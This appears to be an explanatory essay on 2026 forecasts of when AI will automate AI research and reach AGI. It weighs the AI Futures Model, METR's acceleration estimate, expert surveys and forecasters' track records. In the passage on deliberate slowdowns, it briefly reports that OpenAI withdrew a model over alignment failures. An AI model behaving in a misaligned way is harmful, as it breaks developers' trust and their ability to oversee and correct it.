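The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of $10^{17}$. Cotra gave most weight to the three neural-network anchors, then projected algorithmic progress, chip prices and spending to estimate when somebody could afford the training run. Her median was about 2050, which she later moved to about 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. She had given little weight to the lifetime anchor, and its simplest version was too low, since GPT-4 probably used more than $10^{24}$ operations without becoming transformative.

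The biological anchors model accounts for task depth through the length of time before feedback, but it assumes task breadth. It assumes, without testing, that a network with a brain's computing power and enough training can do what a brain does.

In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* quoted Cotra, now at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She was not making a forecast, and she also thinks the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

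### Feedback from research and from the economy

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach by including AI's contribution to AI research, which she had left out. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI in his model takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do 100%, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. A job counts once AI is capable of doing it, even if no company has yet adapted the AI to that job.

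Epoch AI's GATE, released in 2025, adds a model of the economy. In the models by Cotra and Davidson, spending on AI largely follows a path set by the forecaster. In GATE, investors decide how much to spend on compute based on the returns they expect. More compute automates more tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more compute. GATE therefore doesn't have to assume, as simpler projections do, that someone will pay for ever larger training runs. But users still have to specify how much effective compute would automate every task, so GATE is better for comparing scenarios than for finding a date.

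Davidson's model and GATE at least count tasks across the whole economy. The AI Futures Model, which has influenced the forecasts of 2026 far more, focuses on AI research and deals with other work only at the end.

### The AI Futures Model before November

In the AI Futures Project's model, AI first automates coding. It then acquires research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them, until a laboratory no longer needs human researchers. Finally, automated research produces superintelligence. When released in December 2025, the model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* gave the model's date for superintelligence as 2034.

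Kokotajlo then moved his median for the Automated Coder more than a year earlier, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His colleague Eli Lifland moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the August medians.

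| Median date for the Automated Coder | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Halstead | none | none | January 2029 |

The ranges around the medians are very wide. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

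Until August, the model used only METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder would need. The forecasters disliked having to guess how long a horizon would be enough, and they disagreed over whether the horizon's growth would keep accelerating, so they added two other anchors.

The first is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. A simplified version of this method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was doubling engineers' speed, that the gain (the uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an uplift of 20 would amount to an Automated Coder. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

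$$\log_2 19 \times 5 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

That gives May 2028. The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The AI Futures Project calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months from those answers, after allowing for a model that was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months because colleagues he trusts thought growth was slower.

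The starting value matters at least as much. METR's second experiment with software developers gave an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though this is probably a lower bound. Putting these values into the same formula gives quite different dates:

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
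| 1.04 | 5 months | April 2030 |

The other new anchor is revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters extend that relationship to a level at which they think coding would be automated. They expected revenue growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much compute a company devotes to customers.

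Kokotajlo became more confident because all three anchors gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weak evidence, since he guessed the required horizon, uplift and revenue himself. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured parameters that confirmed their views. Lifland also looked at results from the simplified model before choosing his uplift values.

Lifland and Halstead adjusted the model's results by hand. Lifland moved his dates later because the model might contain unknown mistakes and training data might become a bottleneck. Halstead got a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model and lowered it to 60%.

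### What does a 1.7-fold acceleration mean?

In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts these estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI.

There are at least two ways to get that number. One treats the causes as multiplying each other, so that AI's share is an exponent:

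$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$$

The other method splits the extra speed into parts that add together. Without AI's help, progress would run at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI multiplies it by $2/1.2 \approx 1.67$. Both results round to 1.7, so the choice of method makes little difference here.

METR's uncertainty matters much more. METR wouldn't be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 or 3. With the same 80% share, the first formula gives 1.2 and 2.4 for these values. At 1.2, AI would be a useful research tool with a modest effect on the dates.

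If researchers' work and computing for experiments count equally, researchers have to be 2.9 times as productive to speed up progress 1.7-fold.

### The November forecasts

On 10 November, after METR's report, every forecaster on the project thought the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would likely arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to his post quoted in *Quickly, There's No Time* by the blogger Zvi. The forecasters also gave chances of 35% to 65% that TED-AI, an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028.

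They used several methods:

| Method | What it extends | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | the recent rate of AI progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | the growing gain in research speed from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
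| Davidson's toy model | software progress that sustains its own acceleration | sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The calculation from uplift per index point gives December if the staff surveys are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago and all the acceleration has come since. Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if advances in software can keep driving further advances without more hardware.

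The agreement means less than it seems to because most of the methods rely on evidence from one company, including informal surveys of its staff and its models' ratings of their own work.

The AI Futures Model runs many simulations, each with different values for the unknown parameters. For the filtered model, the forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 and looked at when SAR arrived in them. This method includes the effect of further automation, which the simplest extrapolations ignore. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the dates moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in most of the simulations they had kept.

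Such simulations were rare to begin with. Even under Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive, an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4% chance. Filtering assumes that the model is right and that one of its unlikely cases occurred, but a result this surprising is also evidence that the model or METR's estimate is wrong.

Suppose that the prior chance was 4%, and that METR was five times as likely to publish an estimate like this if the acceleration was real as if it was smaller. The chance that it was real would then rise to

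$$\frac{0.04 \times 5}{0.04 \times 5 + 0.96} \approx 17\%$$

If METR was 20 times as likely to do so, the result is 45%. Someone who thought the August model was too cautious could reasonably start well above 4%, and the forecasters say other evidence influenced them too. They looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no strong conclusions, so the February 2027 date depends on a model they think needs repair.

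In the typical filtered simulation, AI also matches the median human researcher's taste by September 2026. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 did about as well as expert humans on research-taste tasks with verifiable answers. Messier evidence is less favourable. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new tests useful, and experts rejected both of the agent-run research projects they judged.

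### When acceleration feeds on itself

AI progress can speed up once without continuing to accelerate. It sustains its own acceleration only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of the next improvement.

Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed number of chips. The company has just spent 12 months doubling the efficiency of its algorithms, so the same chips can now do twice as much AI labour. The next doubling will take $12 \times 1.5/2 = 9$ months if it requires 1.5 times as much work, or 15 months if it requires 2.5 times as much. The table continues both cases and adds a third, in which twice the labour raises research output only 1.4-fold because the company has no additional chips for experiments.

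| Work for each further doubling | Research output after each doubling | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 2 times | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 2.5 times as much | 2 times | 12 months | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 |
| 1.5 times as much | 1.4 times | 12 months | 12.9 | 13.8 | 14.8 |

In the first row, any number of doublings would fit into four years, so progress would continue until algorithms reached some limit on their efficiency. In the third row, progress slows even though the AI is the same and the problems are equally hard. The result can therefore depend on how much a shortage of chips for experiments holds back research, which nobody outside the companies knows well. Better algorithms may also reduce the computing power that experiments need, which would move the third row towards the first. Retraining takes time too. The August version of the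 AI Futures Model began to account for this, which made its final stage somewhat slower.

In September 2026 a paper by Cunningham and colleagues found that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. METR's November estimate doesn't refute this. Anthropic's compute was still growing and people still directed the research, so the company could have doubled its pace without a self-sustaining loop.

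### Did AI cause the acceleration?

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that people concluded too much from METR's findings, which he had largely endorsed in an explainer. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the main cause, but not compute for *experiments*, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, Tadepalli calculates that doubling the usual growth rate of experiment compute would speed up progress 1.24-fold.

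That would explain only part of a twofold acceleration, and other causes would have to account for the remaining factor of about 1.6. Tadepalli expects experiment compute to matter about as much as AI's help, but for that, compute would have to grow even faster. Even then, AI would be an indirect cause of compute's contribution if the company bought more compute because AI had made its researchers more productive.

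Tadepalli also doubts that AI helps researchers as much as they report. His explainer had assumed that AI made them work seven times as fast, which would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. He later calculated that, if so, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. These numbers fit a rule in which research speed grows with the square root of headcount, so a sevenfold speedup has the same effect as multiplying the staff by 49.

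OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind and estimated that the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that implies a speedup of only about 1.3, and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and OpenAI's researchers may use AI differently from Anthropic's. But a question about what people would give up seems harder to answer carelessly than a poll about how many times more productive they feel, and the two produce very different results.

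His other evidence is Google DeepMind's return to the frontier with its Gemini 4 models. If better internal models were the main reason for fast progress, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. The return is some evidence against this explanation, though catching up is easier than leading. Naam makes the related point that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. He also reports an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, though it doesn't establish how much came from AI.

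Zvi largely accepts the acceleration but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless there is a slowdown. His estimate seems a more reasonable reading of the evidence than February 2027, because small changes in the assumed rate of acceleration move the date by years, and the public can't see the evidence that METR found most informative.

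### From AI research to every other job

The forecast for TED-AI needs a further step. A forecaster might give SAR a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance. If TED-AI can't come first, these forecasts imply that an AI able to automate AI research by that date would have a 71% chance of leading to one that beats top experts at nearly everything by the same date. If that chance were 20%, the forecast for TED-AI would fall to 14%.

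The AI Futures Model measures the step from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) on a scale of research ability. One unit is the gap between a median and a top human researcher, and forecasters have to guess how many units TED-AI lies beyond SAR. The model therefore assumes that enough depth in one occupation leads to breadth across all of them. Tadepalli points out that people with later timelines usually dispute this assumption because they think progress beyond AI research will depend on collecting data in other fields. METR's report has no evidence about this assumption.

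A superhuman AI researcher's abilities might carry over to law or management. The experiments with small models give this limited support, since training helped most on tasks similar to those trained on and sometimes worsened performance on less similar ones. Those models were much weaker than a superhuman researcher would be, so the results are only a reason for caution.

Alternatively, automated researchers could build training environments for one occupation after another. They would speed up the engineering but not the wait for results. Suppose preparing a model for one job takes 11 months of engineering and one month of waiting to see which decisions worked. Researchers ten times as fast would cut the year to about two months. If the preparation instead takes two months of engineering and ten of waiting, they would cut it only to a little over ten months. Simulations could replace some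 of the waiting where people understand the work well enough to simulate it.

The best argument for a quick step is that a SAR could invent a better way for AI to learn. People master new jobs without millions of examples, so such a method must be possible, and finding it is AI research. If automated researchers found it quickly, lack of data would matter much less, but nobody knows whether the search would take weeks or years.

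In August, Halstead adjusted for this kind of uncertainty by hand. He gave a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks would stretch the time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI to at least six months. In some simulations he also capped that time at two, five or ten years, to allow for AI that speeds up hardware production. These numbers are reasonable, but they are judgments. The SAR date extrapolates from something Anthropic and METR have tried to measure, but the TED-AI date also depends on an assumption about breadth that nobody has tested on such a system.

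### If companies or governments slow down

All these dates are based on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The November forecasts exclude a "substantial deliberate slowdown". Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast development at the fastest technically feasible pace, after finding that its members had been making different assumptions. If a pause made these dates wrong, that would therefore not refute the forecasts.

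AI companies slowed down at times in 2026, but only briefly. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) recounts that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and test its Astra model. OpenAI later withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment failures, according to Zvi's *AI #188*. In June Anthropic called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump as opponents. In November the AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, called for a pause. A few weeks' delay hardly changes any of the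 forecasts, but a long pause that bound every leading company could move the dates by years. Rodriguez argues that companies won't hold back for much longer than that on their own, because rivals would take their customers, investors and researchers.

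## Surveys, forecasting panels and their track record

The timeline models of 2026 mostly reflect the judgement of a few forecasters. Surveys and panels collect dates from hundreds or thousands of people, but few respondents explain their reasoning. We can therefore judge the dates only by who gave them, what question was asked and how accurate similar forecasts have been.

### The dates people give

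AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

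The table compares their answers with those of LEAP's standing panel and Metaculus's forecasters. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events.

| Source | Who answered | Question | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers | machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers | machines could do every occupation | 2098 |
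| LEAP, April and May 2026 | AI experts | most panelists agree that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP, April and May 2026 | superforecasters | the same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | about 1,900 forecasters | first general AI | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | about 1,800 forecasters | first weakly general AI | August 2028 |

In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' forecast for when AI will be able to do every task has moved earlier each time, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years. If researchers had fully used the evidence they had each time, each revision would have been about as likely to move the date later as earlier. Three revisions in the same direction, two of them large, suggest that the earlier forecasts were too cautious.

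In 2020, Metaculus forecasters expected general AI in about fifty years. At the start of 2025, they expected it around 2031. Their forecast has since moved slightly later, even though AI has improved faster than most people predicted. This may be partly because the question's detailed criteria also require the system to assemble a complicated model car, which it can't learn to do by getting better at mathematics.

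Company leaders give earlier dates than most of these groups. 80,000 Hours quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying in January 2025 that "powerful capabilities" were two to three years away. A year later he said that, if exponential progress continued, AI would be better than people "at essentially everything" within a few years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shortened his estimate from "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024 to three to five years in January 2025, and in June 2026 he said AGI was "only a few years out". Neither man's January 2025 forecast has failed yet, because Amodei's range ends in January 2028 and Hassabis's begins then.

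OpenAI's leaders have made claims that are harder to check. Sam Altman said in July 2026, "We are, like, in the singularity now." Insider.gr (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman hinted that GPT-6 Astra might mark the start of the AGI era. Astra doesn't meet LEAP's definition of AGI, which requires a system that can do most of the work in every desk job.

### Do researchers think scaling is enough?

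All of these questions are about when AGI will arrive, not how. The most direct poll on the scaling claim comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society that surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

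People usually quote this result with the survey's full sample of 475, but respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% would represent about 110 to 200 people. Those who chose the AGI questions may also have had stronger views on the topic than the rest. About two-thirds of the full sample worked in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

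The wording did not specify any methods, so respondents had to decide what counted as a current approach. The panel behind the report worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and published it in March 2025, when reasoning models were only months old. At the time, the best model METR had measured could do one-hour tasks. Most respondents therefore probably took "current approaches" to mean large pretrained models, perhaps with some RL on mathematics and code. They could hardly have been thinking of RL in thousands of environments, agents that work for days, or harnesses that preserve a model's reasoning, which developers had barely begun to use.

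Some respondents evidently expected AGI to need a different kind of system. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques, which apply explicit logical rules, would have to make up at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning. It's hard to say whether later events proved them wrong. OpenAI's models, which are neural networks, solved open problems in mathematics, but they often used Lean, a symbolic system, to check their proofs.

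The AAAI panel also listed abilities that current systems lacked, including long-term planning, continual learning and the structured memory for past events that people have, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Models have since become much better at long tasks, while continual learning remains largely unsolved. The panel was therefore probably too pessimistic about long-term planning and right about continual learning.

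A respondent could also answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI soon, because the question was about scaling alone and laboratories also invent new methods. Yann LeCun still calls large language models a dead end for human-level intelligence, but 80,000 Hours reports that he expects AGI in "several years". The poll is decent evidence that most researchers in early 2025 didn't believe scaling alone would be enough. It isn't evidence that AGI is far off, and it can't show what those researchers would think of later methods.

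### Why the answers are decades apart

The strangest difference is still the illogical one within the AI Impacts survey, whose latest date for automating every occupation is 56 years after its date for every task. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different participants answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But with groups this large, the wording of the questions is a more likely cause of the gap than differences between the participants. According to Portfolio, the researchers don't know why the gap is so wide.

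Part of the explanation may be that respondents' estimates rise slowly over time. In the 2023 round, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports in full, the estimated chance that machines could do every task rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or about two percentage points a year. The chance that every occupation could be automated rose from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a point a year. At those rates, lowering every estimate by ten points would delay the 50% date by about five years for tasks and twenty for occupations. The two forecasts were ten years apart at the 10% mark and 69 years apart at the 50% mark, so quoting the 50% dates exaggerates a moderate disagreement.

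Respondents may also have pictured typical tasks when asked about "every task", but the job that would take longest to automate when asked about "every occupation". The gap between the two forecasts was about 105 years in 2022 and has nearly halved since, which suggests that researchers have no settled idea of how much breadth either milestone requires. This is a serious weakness in the survey as evidence on the scaling claim, because breadth is what is in dispute.

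Conditions attached to a question can change the date too. LEAP's 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel. Combining the two medians gives only a rough answer, but it puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$$

The panel's 50% date without the condition is therefore later than 2050. The AI Impacts questions had a different condition, that science "continues undisrupted". Respondents who expected a war or a long regulatory pause should have left that out of their forecast, so 2042 is probably earlier than the date those researchers actually expected.

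An earlier LEAP question shows how easily people misread such numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each as the best match. The answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first presented as a probability. It later corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of panelists to call it rapid, would answer 23%. An expert who sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that all panelists will call it rapid would give the same answer.

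Forecasts also depend on who answers, though this effect is hard to separate from that of the question's wording. AI Impacts thinks its sample under-represents staff of the leading AI companies because those companies now publish less at the conferences it drew on. These staff have seen the newest models and have a financial interest in them. LEAP's panel includes economists and policy researchers, while Metaculus attracts people who enjoy forecasting and follow AI closely. Metaculus's date for general AI is 18 years earlier than the LEAP experts', and nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from its easier criteria and how much from its users.

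Experts on the same panel also disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. But according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of experts said at least 81% and another quarter said 30% or less.

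In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue against asking researchers for predictions at all, because doing so treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. The first point is fair, but LEAP shows that a good survey can report both the uncertainty and the disagreement. We also need numerical forecasts to find out afterwards who was wrong.

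### Scoring recent forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article on AGI by 2030, joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened by October 2026.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
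| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | AI passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

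Todd's forecasts for the first two rows were already higher than most. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* had similarly concluded from benchmark results that the median expert on the institute's own panel was substantially underestimating progress.

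The largest miss was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one less than two years later. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, because he expected a gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. The survey's dates are also hard to reconcile. Its date for machines doing every task better than people was 2042, and those tasks include mathematics, so the date for solving such a problem should have been earlier than 2042. Respondents seem to have answered each question without checking it against the others, which makes the 2042 date less credible too.

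Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated every percentage point on a benchmark as equally hard to gain, when going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index shows how large an error that second mistake can cause. Suppose a benchmark has a steepness of 0.2 and the best models gain a steady 14 index points a year. Starting from 0.3%, the best score would be about 5% after one year, 46% after two and 93% after three. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first year's rise would predict about 10% for the second year instead of 46%.

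Scoring forecasts early favors the finding that AI progressed faster than expected. In October 2026, AI could already have beaten a forecast for the end of the year, but it couldn't yet have fallen short of one, because two months remained. For example, Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue looks much too high, but it couldn't yet be counted as a miss. The mathematics and programming results exceeded the forecasts by too much for this bias to explain. The bias matters more for revenue, where the superforecasters were off by only about half a year.

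*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, did unusually well. It described AI automating AI research in 2027, with superintelligence soon after. Todd cites an August 2026 estimate by Lifland and colleagues that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write the scenario, so this is a self-assessment, but some of it is easy to check. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

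If the whole scenario ran at 70% to 90% of its speed, events it placed at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. But its predictions for the period so far are mostly of better agents, more spending and higher revenue, which a forecaster could make by extending trends. Getting revenue right is weak evidence for the scenario's distinctive prediction, that automated research will make AI progress several times faster.

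### Forecasts that were too early

Some well-known forecasts have already proved too early. In April 2024, Elon Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. Two years later, the best models still scored under 1% on puzzle games that untrained people can solve. Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies were usually only a little too optimistic, since what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. That error is small in absolute terms for a forecast of a few months, but if the same ratio of up to three applied to a three-year forecast, the event could take nine years.

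The economy has also changed much less than benchmark scores have. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Someone who knew in 2024 how good AI would be at mathematics and programming by late 2026, and used that to predict job losses, would probably have predicted far too many.

Economists expect gradual change. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* describes a survey of nearly 200 economists, AI professionals, policy researchers and superforecasters. The median economist expected the share of American adults who have or want a job to fall from 62.6% to 61% by 2030 and to 58.3% by 2050, partly because the population is ageing. That is a small decline for a period in which many AI experts expect AGI. The economists may doubt that AGI will arrive by then, or expect it to change more jobs than it eliminates.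 They could also be making the mistake that superforecasters made about benchmarks, but nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet.

### From benchmark forecasts to a date for AGI

Experts underestimated progress on nearly every benchmark, so their dates for AGI may also be too late. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. It reached 94% in 13 months, about four times as fast as Todd expected. If LEAP's experts underestimated the pace of progress towards AGI by the same factor, the 24 years between 2026 and 2050 would shrink to six, and AGI would arrive in 2032. No correction is needed if their judgement about AGI is as accurate as forecasters' judgement about jobs and growth has been.

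The choice between those two corrections depends on whether AGI is more like a benchmark or a change in the labour market. LEAP's definition is closer to a labour-market change because it also sets conditions on price and commercial availability. Company leaders often mean something closer to very high test scores, which would justify a larger correction.

Forecasters who predicted FrontierMath scores knew that AI had to solve a fixed set of problems, so they only had to estimate how fast it would improve. For AGI, they must also guess how much improvement is enough, and nothing in the recent record has tested that guess. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes a similar point about experts in general, who can't have a track record on AGI because it hasn't happened yet.

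A good forecasting record in one field may not carry over to another. Superforecasters had the best record of anyone at predicting elections and wars, but were among the worst at predicting AI benchmarks. People who predicted benchmarks well could also fail at predicting the automation of law firms and hospitals. Their successes on benchmarks are also less independent than they appear. AI's mathematics, programming and time horizon all improved for related reasons, so anyone who assumed that the trend since 2024 would continue would have got most of them about right.

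The record still justifies moving AGI forecasts somewhat earlier. Experts who underestimated AI progress in mathematics, programming and task length probably also somewhat underestimated progress toward AGI, since it requires all three, so LEAP's forecast of 2050 is more likely to be too late than too early. Moving it all the way to 2032 would require evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress in other kinds of work just as badly. The Forecasting Research Institute could test this by asking its panel to predict how well AI will do on paid freelance projects, or on a new employee's first three months of assignments, and scoring the answers within a year or two.
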